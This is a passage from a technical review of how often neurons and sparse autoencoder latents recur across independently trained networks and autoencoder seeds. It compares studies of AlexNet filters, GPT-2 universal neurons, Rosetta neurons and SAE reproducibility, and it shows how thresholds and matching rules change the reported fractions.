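where a and b run over the binned activations of the two filters. Mutual information detects any statistical dependence. It would pick up, for example, a filter that responds when another is moderately active but not when the other is weak or strong, a relation that can leave the correlation near zero. They estimated it from 60,000 random samples, with bins that each held 5% of a filter's values and an extra bin for values around zero.

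The results were qualitatively the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 did not change. However, the comparison covered only the eight best and eight worst matches, while the recurrence fraction depends on the filters whose best correlation is near 0.5.

A filter that matches no single filter in another network may still match a combination of them. Li and colleagues tested this with a linear regression that predicts each filter in one network from all the filters in the same layer of the other, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In conv1, predictions that used an average of 4.7 filters had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty and 0.517 under the heaviest penalty. If 0.517 is the error of a useless prediction, those filters achieve 81% of the improvement possible without the penalty. In conv2, an average of 2.5 filters achieve 86%.

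The same regression worked poorly in conv3 to conv5, but this is weak evidence that those layers differ between networks. In conv5, the error was 0.484 with no penalty and 0.477 with the heaviest penalty. Removing the penalty can't increase a fully optimised regression's error on the data it was fitted to, so the fitting procedure had probably not found the best solution, a possibility Li and colleagues also mention.

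### Five seeds of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They used copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 that other researchers had retrained in two sizes from five seeds. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096, or 98,304. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large collection of English text, through each model.

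Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes. The correlation of two neurons depends only on their means, their sums of squares and the sum of their products, so the researchers kept running totals instead. For GPT-2 medium, they still had to compute almost 10 billion correlations for each pair of models.

For each neuron i of the first model, they computed the excess correlation

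ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [maxⱼ r(i, j) − maxⱼ r̄(i, j)],

where M is the set of the four other models. The first maximum runs over all neurons j of model m, in every layer. The second runs over random mixtures of neurons, which come from multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers. A neuron counts as universal if ϱᵢ is above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (1.27%) passed, though the paper reports 1.23%. The fraction was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family with the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. The often-quoted range of 1 to 5% comes from these three results.

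Because the formula averages over models, a neuron can pass even if it lacks a counterpart in one of them. For example, excess correlations of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.625. Such cases are probably uncommon. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best correlation in each model and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over universal ones.

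Max-correlation matching also allows several neurons to share one counterpart, and universal neurons often have near-duplicates in their own model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons for a single feature, the marker at the beginning of a text. GPT-2 small has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models, so shared counterparts may account for part of its higher fraction of universal neurons. Matching neurons one-to-one would show how large that part is. However, few of the near-duplicates have almost identical weights, so they may respond alike to a common feature but differently to rarer ones.

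### What subtracting the baseline does to the count

The baseline is nearly always positive, so subtracting it makes the test stricter. In effect, the threshold for a neuron's raw correlation becomes 0.5 plus that neuron's baseline. Suppose a neuron's best correlations with the four other models average 0.68 and its baseline averages 0.22. It would pass a raw threshold of 0.5, but its excess correlation is 0.46, so it doesn't count.

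The effect of the random-mixture baseline depends on how correlated the neurons in a layer are. If a layer's 4,096 neurons were uncorrelated and equally variable, even a neuron with a perfect counterpart would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the best of 4,096 random mixtures. If a few strong signals drive many neurons, almost any mixture picks up those signals, so neurons that follow them have high baselines.

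This can exclude some very good matches. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can never count as universal, even if it has a perfect counterpart in every model. Subtraction can also change which of two neurons ranks higher:

| | Best correlation | Baseline | Excess | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

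Of the two, only neuron 2 is universal, although neuron 1 has a much better match. Dividing each neuron's excess by its largest possible value, 1 minus the baseline, would reverse their ranking.

The baseline's random mixtures come from a trained model and carry almost the same information as its neurons, but along arbitrary directions, so the baseline also differs from the level that two unrelated networks would reach. If two networks shared an entire activation space but their neurons pointed in unrelated directions within it, the excess correlations would be near zero. The 1 to 5% therefore measures how often individual neurons recur beyond what a shared space alone would produce.

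### Which neurons pass

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally respond very strongly, whereas most other neurons have a nearly normal distribution of activations. Many universal neurons have an obvious interpretation. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, to a grammatical form, or to a topic such as places in Canada.

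Part of this contrast may come from Pearson correlation, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. If two neurons both reach 10 on the same 0.1% of tokens, and their activity on the other 99.9% is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their correlation is 0.91. A correlation between ranks would be close to zero. Pearson correlation is arguably the better choice for a neuron that responds to a rare word, since the rare strong responses are what matter. But it makes a high score easier to reach for such neurons than for neurons whose activity varies moderately on every token.

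### Three thresholds at three stages of training

Gurnee and colleagues plot the full distribution of excess correlations but count neurons only at a threshold of 0.5. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* gives fractions for three thresholds, using 5 million tokens from the Pile and the five GPT-2 small models from the same retraining project at 25%, 50% and 75% of training.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
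|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At 300,000 steps, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the number of universal neurons from about 4,200 to about 900. But the threshold hardly affects their relative growth over training. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the fraction of neurons that are universal rises by 18% to 21% of its initial value at every threshold.

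These fractions are also defined slightly differently from those of Gurnee and colleagues. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applies the threshold to each pair of models separately and then averages the four fractions. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 counts in two of the four pairs. Under the earlier method it doesn't count, because its average of 0.475 is below the threshold.

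Applying the threshold pair by pair should usually give the higher figure. At 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons lie between 0.4 and 0.5 but only 3.3% lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so variation between pairs pushes more neurons above 0.5 than below it. This fits the results of 5.71% here and 4.16% in the earlier study. The studies also differ in training stage and amount of text, so the change in definition may not explain the whole difference.

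More than 80% of universal neurons still passed the universality test at a later checkpoint. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. Some of the neurons that failed may have started barely above the 0.5 threshold and changed very little.

### Rosetta neurons and scale

In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues published counts for much larger models. They call a pair of neurons from two models Rosetta neurons if the two are mutual nearest neighbours in Pearson correlation, searching across all layers of both models. They set no minimum correlation, so a pair with a correlation of 0.2 counts if neither neuron has a better match in the other model.

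The study compares models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia with OPT or OPT with Qwen-2.5, rather than models that differ only in seed. The paired models differ in architecture and training data. They also split text into different tokens, so the researchers divided the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activity within the resulting pieces. For images, they used 50,000 generated pictures to compare image generators with models that classify or describe images.

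The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as N^α in both language and vision models, where N is the total number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. Dravid and colleagues report these exponents instead of percentages, but if the count is cN^α, the share is cN^(α − 1), which falls as N grows. The language models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fifty-fold increase, the count rises by a factor of 7 to 15, and the share falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value. On the project's web page, Dravid and colleagues describe Rosetta neurons as vanishing as a fraction of all neurons. This is true of the fitted curve in the limit, but the measured range ends well before that.

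Mutual matching without a threshold can produce many accidental pairs. In a table of independent random similarities between two sets of n units, each entry has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being the largest in both its row and its column. With n² entries, this gives about n/2 mutual pairs, so about half of all units would appear to recur.

Real activations behave very differently. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number didn't grow systematically with model size. This is probably because a few neurons become the nearest neighbour of many others, so few pairs are mutual. Untrained networks also produced few matches and no trend, so the power law doesn't come from the matching rule alone.

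The researchers used the looser rule, which accepts a pair of neurons if each is among the other's k most similar, to compare Pythia with OPT and image generators with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In both cases the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. When the researchers applied a stricter rule and counted only neurons that recur across three families, the number still grew more slowly than the models did.

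The choice of input images affected which neurons matched more than how many matched. In a test with two image models, generated pictures yielded about 93 Rosetta neurons for every 100 that real photographs yielded. The overlap between the two sets, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was about 0.8, so about 86 of those 93 also appeared with real photographs.

The exception is DINOv3, a family of image models in which the count doesn't rise steadily with size, although it does in the earlier DINOv2. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a change in training that keeps the statistics of DINOv3's intermediate activations close to their values from earlier in training.

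### Why a looser rule could leave the exponent unchanged

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for neurons. The feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Its isolation sᵣ is the variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The network maximises

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

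where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit.

At the optimum, an extra unit of isolation brings the same benefit for every feature that has some. This gives 1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β, where r₀ is the rank beyond which features get no isolation. Substituting this into the constraint shows that r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), so an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between 2 and 1.4.

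If the unrelated activity in two equally large networks is independent, the neurons for feature r have a correlation of sᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), or 1 − (r/r₀)^β. The number of features with a correlation above c is then

r₀(1 − c)^(1/β).

A stricter threshold reduces the factor (1 − c)^(1/β) but does not affect how r₀ grows with N. This would explain why changing k affected the counts but not the exponents.

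The formula is less accurate at predicting how quickly the count falls as the threshold rises. In GPT-2 small, the fraction at an excess correlation of 0.5 is 2.4 times the fraction at 0.6. If the typical baseline is 0.2, these thresholds correspond to raw correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, for which the formula predicts a ratio of 1.2 to 1.3. With a baseline of 0.3, the predicted ratio is 1.4 to 1.6. This comparison assumes that exponents measured across families also hold across seeds. Still, close matches seem to be rarer in trained models than the theory implies, even if it correctly describes how their number grows.

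### How much the criterion explains

| Study | Networks | Similarity | Rule | Threshold | Recurrence fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet variant, two seeds | Correlation, no baseline | Probably best match, same layer | 0.5 | 83%, 63%, 37%, 8%, 25% (conv1 to conv5) |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small, five seeds | Excess correlation | Best match in any layer, averaged over models | 0.5 | 4.16% |
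| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, five seeds | Excess correlation | Same | 0.5 | 1.27% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M, several seeds | Excess correlation | Same | 0.5 | 1.26% |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | GPT-2 small, five seeds, 75% of training | Excess correlation | Best match, each pair separately | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 11.33%, 5.71%, 2.41% |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pairs from different model families | Correlation, no baseline | Mutual nearest neighbours | None | Falls as N^(−0.5) to N^(−0.3) |

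Only one row of the table varies the matching criterion and holds everything else fixed. In that row, for GPT-2 small at 75% of training, the choice of threshold changes the fraction of recurring neurons by a factor of 4.7.

That row also gives a rough estimate of the fraction of GPT-2 small's neurons that would recur under the image classifiers' criterion, a raw correlation of 0.5. If the baseline is 0.1, this equals an excess of 0.4, which gives about 11%. If the baseline is 0.2, it equals an excess of 0.3. The fraction roughly doubles when the excess threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and another doubling at 0.3 would bring it to a little over 20%. Across the image classifiers' five layers, about 478 of 1,376 filters recur, or 35%. The difference in criterion could therefore explain much of the gap between 35% and GPT-2 small's 5.71%, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from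 the architecture, the training data, or the difference between images and text.

The fraction of recurring neurons varies widely with depth, even when the criterion stays the same. It drops from 37% in conv3 to 8% in conv4, although both layers have 384 filters and the same number of image positions. A single percentage for a whole network can hide differences this large.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, but under the same test, 4.16% of neurons recurred in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The criterion can't directly explain this gap, but other differences between the models might. They encode word positions differently and differ in their use of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also learned from different text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also supplied the text for the comparison, while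 GPT-2 was trained on another collection.

The effect of scale is uncertain for models that differ only in seed. The share of universal neurons falls from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, as it does for Rosetta neurons, but the number of universal neurons also falls, from about 1,530 to 1,253. The exponents for Rosetta neurons would predict between 2,500 and 3,050 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, a share of 2.5% to 3.1% instead of the observed 1.27%. The two methods may respond differently to scale, since a fixed threshold removes weak matches that mutual matching keeps, and the baseline can change with layer width. Gurnee and colleagues treat GPT-2 small as an outlier because Pythia-160M, which is similarly small, has almost the same fraction of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium.

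## Counts of recurring sparse autoencoder features

Studies of recurring SAE latents, unlike the neuron counts, usually keep the network fixed and change only the autoencoder's seed. A latent that doesn't recur therefore shows that SAE training can produce different dictionaries for the same activations, not that two networks differ. A latent that recurs in every SAE also may not exist in a network trained from another seed. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, tests this on nine Pythia-70M language models trained from different seeds. An SAE moved directly from one model to another reconstructed the activations very badly. The post explains this by proposing that the models' features match only up to an unknown rotation, which comparing SAEs trained on a single network could not detect.

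Counts from SAEs trained on the same network give a baseline for counts from SAEs trained on different networks. If two SAEs trained on one network share only 42% of their latents, then finding that SAEs from two networks also share 42% gives no reason to think that the networks' features differ.

The SAEs must also start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think other researchers' success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed.

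### Two autoencoders and a strict rule

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens.

The researchers matched the latents of each pair of SAEs one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M share 42% of their latents, and two SAEs with 131,000 latents for a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B share 30%.

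Including the encoder makes the test stricter. Suppose a latent has a decoder cosine of 0.85 with its partner but an encoder cosine of 0.65. The two latents add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but may activate on different inputs. A count based only on decoders would include this latent, while Paulo and Belrose's rule would exclude it.

An earlier blog post from their organisation, EleutherAI, reported 53% instead of 42%. The post describes the same layer, dictionary size, amount of training data, rule and threshold. It also gives the same average similarities for latents whose two assignments agree and for the rest. Paulo and Belrose's paper gives 42% in both its first version, from January 2025, and its final one, and neither explains the change. The post may have counted latents whose two cosines averaged at least 0.7, since its figures plot that average, instead of requiring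 each cosine to reach 0.7. The latent in the example above, with an average of 0.75, would then pass. Different training runs could also account for the gap, although the identical average similarities make that less likely.

The post explains that the cosine threshold of 0.7 was chosen because it excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder assignments disagree. At most 58% of the latents can have conflicting assignments, so once both cosines have to reach 0.7, also requiring the same partner removes less than 0.6% of the dictionary. If the encoder affects the 42% figure, it does so through its own cosine threshold.

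### From two runs to ninety-six

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and applied their rule to all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so about 65% recurred at least once. For an average pair of these SAEs, the same rule gives a recurrence fraction of 42%, if the first pair was typical.

If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the other eight runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. The observed share was 35%, so some latents recur often and others hardly ever. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one SAE and got a significantly better fit when the curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique however many SAEs one trained, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

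Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate a reappearance rate for each latent. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, 64 of which are active per input. A latent counts as reappearing in another run if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder vector in that run, regardless of the encoder weights.

| Requirement | Share of latents |
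|---|---|
| Reappears in at least 5 of the 95 other runs | 90% |
| Reappears in another run, averaged over runs | about 75% |
| Reappears in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |

Gerasimov and colleagues classify 10% of latents as unstable because they reappear in at most 5% of runs, and the first row is based on this figure. An author could honestly describe the same set of SAEs as 90%, 75% or 52% reproducible.

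The overall mean is 75%, so the 38% of latents between the stable and unstable groups must reappear in somewhat over 60% of runs on average. Many of them fall just below the 95% cutoff for the stable group. Among latents with good automatic explanations, 6,547 reappear in at least 95% of runs and another 1,053 in 90 to 95%, so lowering the cutoff to 90% would raise the stable count for these latents by 16%.

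Elsewhere, the paper reports stable and unstable shares of 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, and it doesn't explain the difference. Using fewer SAEs could have caused it. With ten comparison runs, for example, a latent has to reappear in all ten to reach 95%, and even a latent with a true rate of 97% would do so only 74% of the time.

### Counting latents or counting activity

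These fractions weight every latent equally, although some are active far more often than others. In the GPT-2 SAEs, stable latents are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The average over all latents is 64/16,384, or 0.39%. Unstable latents therefore make up 10% of the dictionary but produce only about 4.5% of its activations, while the stable 52% produce about 59%.

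Song and colleagues found a similar relation in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M. They paired its latents one-to-one with those of a second SAE and grouped the pairs by how often both latents were active. The mean decoder cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest group, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents tend to have no counterpart, but a significant number of unshared latents were more active than latents that recurred in every run, so the relation wasn't monotonic.

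Recurrence also varies with the kind of feature. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of what activates each latent. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. Unstable latents more often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", and stable ones to constructions such as "so as to". Latents that don't recur can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found latents that appeared in only one of their SAEs but had accurate explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

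### A mean instead of a fraction

The score for agreement between seeds that Song and colleagues checked against planted features is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite its name, it averages cosines. For two dictionaries of n decoder directions, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where the maximum runs over all one-to-one assignments π. It has no threshold and ignores the encoder.

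TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Song and colleagues present these results as evidence against the pessimism that followed Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure. They searched over sparsity settings and chose the ones with the highest PW-MCC, so these scores are the best they found. On Pythia, the best setting was k = 20, the smallest they tried.

A mean matched cosine of 0.8 does not imply that 80% of latents recur, and the mean and the fraction that recur can rank dictionaries differently. Here are the matched cosines for two hypothetical pairs of SAEs with ten latents each.

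| | Matched cosines | Mean | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | ten at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| Second pair | five at 1.00, five at 0.66 | 0.83 | 50% | 50% |

The second pair has the higher mean, but at a threshold of 0.7 its recurrence fraction is only half that of the first pair. Its five weaker matches fall just below the threshold, so they add 0.33 to the mean but nothing to the fraction. At a threshold of 0.9, the second pair has the higher fraction.

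More generally, if a fraction f of the matched cosines reaches 0.7, their mean m must satisfy

0.7f ≤ m ≤ f + 0.7(1 − f).

The mean is at its lower limit when every match has a similarity of exactly 0.7 and all other features have 0, and it approaches its upper limit when every match is perfect and all other features fall just below 0.7. A mean of 0.8 is therefore compatible with any fraction from 33% to 100%. A fraction of 42% is compatible with any mean from 0.29 to 0.83, so a single pair of SAEs could have both a PW-MCC of 0.80 and a decoder recurrence fraction of 42%.

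Song and colleagues give enough detail to narrow down what fraction of their matched SAE features have a cosine above 0.7. Of 16,383 matched pairs on Pythia, 13,640 have a cosine of at least 0.58. Those pairs must average about 0.9 for the overall mean to be 0.82, which puts the fraction above 0.7 between 54% and 83%.

The choice of summary probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement with Paulo and Belrose. In their SAEs, the average similarity is 0.72 where the two assignments agree and 0.33 elsewhere. These values put the overall average between 0.49 and 0.72, depending on how many latents are in each group. This is below 0.82, although it probably includes encoder cosines, which PW-MCC leaves out. Paulo and Belrose also used SAEs with twice as many latents, trained on a different part of the network, and found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

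The mean cosine can be modest even when almost no features match. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs with 512 latents on small networks that solve physical equations. Across SAE seeds, the mean matched cosine was 0.353, but only 1.5% of the cosines exceeded 0.7. Chance alone would produce most of that mean. The best of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.27, and a one-to-one assignment of random directions averages slightly less.

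### Three summaries of the same dictionaries

Jedryszek and Crook tested whether a penalty on an SAE's weights makes its latents more reproducible. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty sums their squares. They first trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using three seeds per setting. In some settings, the decoder started as a copy of the encoder and its directions kept a length of 1, which is common practice for language models. This setup appears in the table as a tied start.

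The mean and the first fraction use each latent's highest absolute decoder cosine. The strict fraction uses Paulo and Belrose's rule. A latent is live if the cosine between its own encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1.

| Start | Weight penalty | Mean best cosine | Above 0.7 | Strictly shared | Strictly shared, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | None | 0.240 | 3.57% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
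| Untied | L1 | 0.326 | 4.66% | 3.21% | 0.60% |
| Untied | L2 | 0.506 | 7.38% | 4.91% | 2.90% |
| Tied | None | 0.478 | 48.28% | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Tied | L1 | 0.549 | 51.62% | 14.07% | 14.10% |
| Tied | L2 | 0.386 | 42.88% | 12.54% | 22.50% |

The pattern in the imaginary example also occurs in real SAEs. The untied SAEs with an L2 penalty have a higher mean than the tied SAEs without a penalty (0.506 against 0.478), but less than a sixth as many latents above 0.7.

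Whether the L2 penalty makes tied SAEs more reproducible also depends on the summary statistic. The penalty lowers the mean from 0.478 to 0.386 and the fraction above 0.7 from 48% to 43%, but it raises the strictly shared fraction sevenfold, and thirteenfold among live latents. A likely reason is that the penalty makes many latents collapse, which lowers an average over the whole dictionary, while more of the surviving latents agree in both encoder and decoder. If all the strictly shared latents are live, about 56% of the dictionary is live.

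Excluding latents that aren't live can also lower the fraction. In the untied SAEs with an L1 penalty, the strict fraction falls from 3.21% to 0.60%, so most of the latents that pass the strict rule there apparently fail the test for being live.

On the language model Pythia-70M, an L2 penalty raised all three summary measures among live latents, but by different amounts. The mean best cosine roughly doubled, from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The share of latents with a best cosine above 0.7 rose about fivefold, from under 10% to about 50%, and the strictly shared fraction rose more than tenfold, from under 2% to about 35%.

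Part of that last increase comes from the smaller denominator. At k = 40, the SAE without a penalty had 16,384 live latents and the one with a penalty had 1,699. The strict fractions correspond to fewer than 330 shared latents without the penalty and about 600 with it, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE trained without a penalty but with only about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they have not yet tested this.

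The strict rule gives 42% on Pythia-160M but less than 2% on Pythia-70M without a penalty. The two studies use nearly identical criteria, so the gap must come from the models, the layers or how the SAEs were trained.

### Differences between autoencoder types

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, using a dictionary size of 16,384 and the same decoder test. The table shows versions with about 60 active latents per input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

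| Type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activity | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

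In this table, SAEs with better reconstruction tend to have a smaller share of stable latents. Within TopK, raising k from 32 to 80 increases explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 and reduces the stable share from 62% to 50%. However, stability can differ at the same explained variance. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents also explains 0.902 of the variance, and 60% of its latents are stable.

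Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE from existing ones. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE.

Song and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, TopK came first with a PW-MCC of 0.82, JumpReLU scored 0.49, and ReLU with an activity penalty came last with 0.47. They attribute ReLU's low score largely to latents that are rarely or never active and match poorly. PW-MCC gives these latents the same weight as any others. If live latents had an average cosine of 0.8 and dead ones were at the chance level of about 0.14, half the dictionary would have to be dead to produce a score of 0.47.

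The GPT-2 SAEs of this type can't contain many dead latents, because only 0.3% of their latents are unstable and a dead latent would rarely have a match above 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues used an additional loss to train inactive latents. The conflicting rankings may therefore depend more on how each team dealt with dead latents than on the choice between a mean and a fraction. The rankings also depend on the base model, since JumpReLU rose to second place on Gemma-2-2B, with a score of 0.74.

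Even within one study, a larger dictionary can look more reproducible by one measure and less reproducible by another. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 8.0% to 5.1%, but the stable share also fell, from 44.7% to 43.2%. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share fell from 4.2% to 2.1% and the stable share from 65% to 59%. Across all nine layers they tested in three models, the stable share fell in seven and rose in two, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs overlap less holds often but not always.

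Paulo and Belrose found more overlap across seeds after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained on up to 10 billion tokens, found the same, but the unstable share of features in their GPT-2 SAEs levelled off at about 8% while the stable share kept rising slowly.

### Which choices move the counts most

Paulo and Belrose found that the matching rule has the smallest effect, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 97.8% of the latents that pass under either one-to-one assignment or best matching pass under both. Every latent that passes under one-to-one assignment also passes under best matching, so one-to-one assignment loses 2.2% of the matches. This would lower a recurrence fraction of 75% to about 73%.

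The other choices can change the result much more.

| Change in the criterion | SAEs | Recurrence fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Best match to one-to-one assignment | GPT-2 | 75% to about 73% |
| Average over runs to at least 95% of runs | GPT-2 | 75% to 52% |
| One other run to any of eight | Pythia-160M | 42% to 65% |
| Threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 | Physics networks | 1.5% to 0.2% |
| All latents to live latents | MNIST, tied, L2 penalty | 12.5% to 22.5% |
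| Decoder only to strict rule | MNIST, tied, L2 penalty | 42.9% to 12.5% |
| Decoder only to strict rule | MNIST, tied, no penalty | 48.3% to 1.7% |

Requiring agreement between encoders as well as decoders probably has the largest effect, but no study has isolated it. Jedryszek and Crook's strict rule also replaces best matches with a one-to-one assignment, in addition to adding the encoder's cosine and requiring both assignments to give the same partner. If the assignment matters as little on MNIST as it does on GPT-2, nearly all of the drop in the recurring fraction from 48.3% to 1.7% comes from the encoder requirement. The effect should be smaller where encoder and decoder similarities rise and fall together, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M. It also depends on training, since the strict rule divides the recurring fraction by 28 without a weight penalty and by 3.4 with an L2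 penalty.

Changing the number of runs in which a latent must reappear shifts the fraction of latents counted as recurring by about 23 percentage points in both the GPT-2 and Pythia-160M SAEs.

Changing the threshold in Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep changed the percentages but not the ranking. At every threshold, ReLU autoencoders were the most stable, JumpReLU was in the middle, and TopK and BatchTopK were nearly identical to each other.

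Explanations of the latents offer some independent support for a cutoff in this region. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of two matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for cosines above 0.58, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and lower still for cosines below 0.34. Pairs with high cosines therefore tend to have similar meanings, but the top group is too broad to show whether 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 is the best cutoff.

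At any reasonable threshold, SAEs for a trained network have a larger share of stable latents than SAEs for an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, the SAEs for the trained network kept a large stable group, while the stable share collapsed in those for the random network, leaving most latents unstable. This is a stronger control than a comparison with random directions, because these SAEs had also learned to reconstruct real activations. SAE training alone therefore doesn't produce the stable latents. Scores for automatic explanations didn't reliably distinguish the two networks, since latents from the random network could also score highly.

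## Shared spaces without shared units

Two layers can share a space while none of their units match, as the 45° rotation showed. Trained networks also often score high on shared space but low on unit matching. One interpretation is that the same mechanism recurs in a different basis, and the seed determines only which axes the network uses. Another is that a score that ignores rotation is too permissive and would be high even for networks that had learned different features.

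### Groups of neurons that reproduce each other

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of neurons, an approach between matching single units and comparing whole layers. The method represents each neuron as a vector of its responses to all the inputs. A group X from one network and a group Y from another match with error ε if every vector in X lies within ε times its own length of some weighted sum of the vectors in Y, and vice versa. The union of two matches is also a match, so there is exactly one largest match, called the maximum match. The similarity score is the share of all neurons in the two layers that belong to the maximum match.

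The algorithm starts with every neuron in both layers. It deletes each neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce, and repeats this check until none fail. Repeating the check can have a large effect, because each deletion leaves fewer neurons to reproduce those in the other layer.

In the 45° example, the two units of each network span the same plane before the ReLU, so the score is 1 even at ε = 0. After the ReLU, both units of A have an error of 0.58, while the units of B have errors of 0.71 and 0. At ε = 0.6, only the B unit with an error of 0.71 fails at first. Removing it raises the errors of A's units to 0.71, so they fail too, leaving nothing to reproduce B's other unit. The score is therefore 0 at ε = 0.70 and 1 at ε = 0.71. Wang and colleagues mostly used activations after the ReLU, so a low score doesn't rule out a common space before the ReLU.

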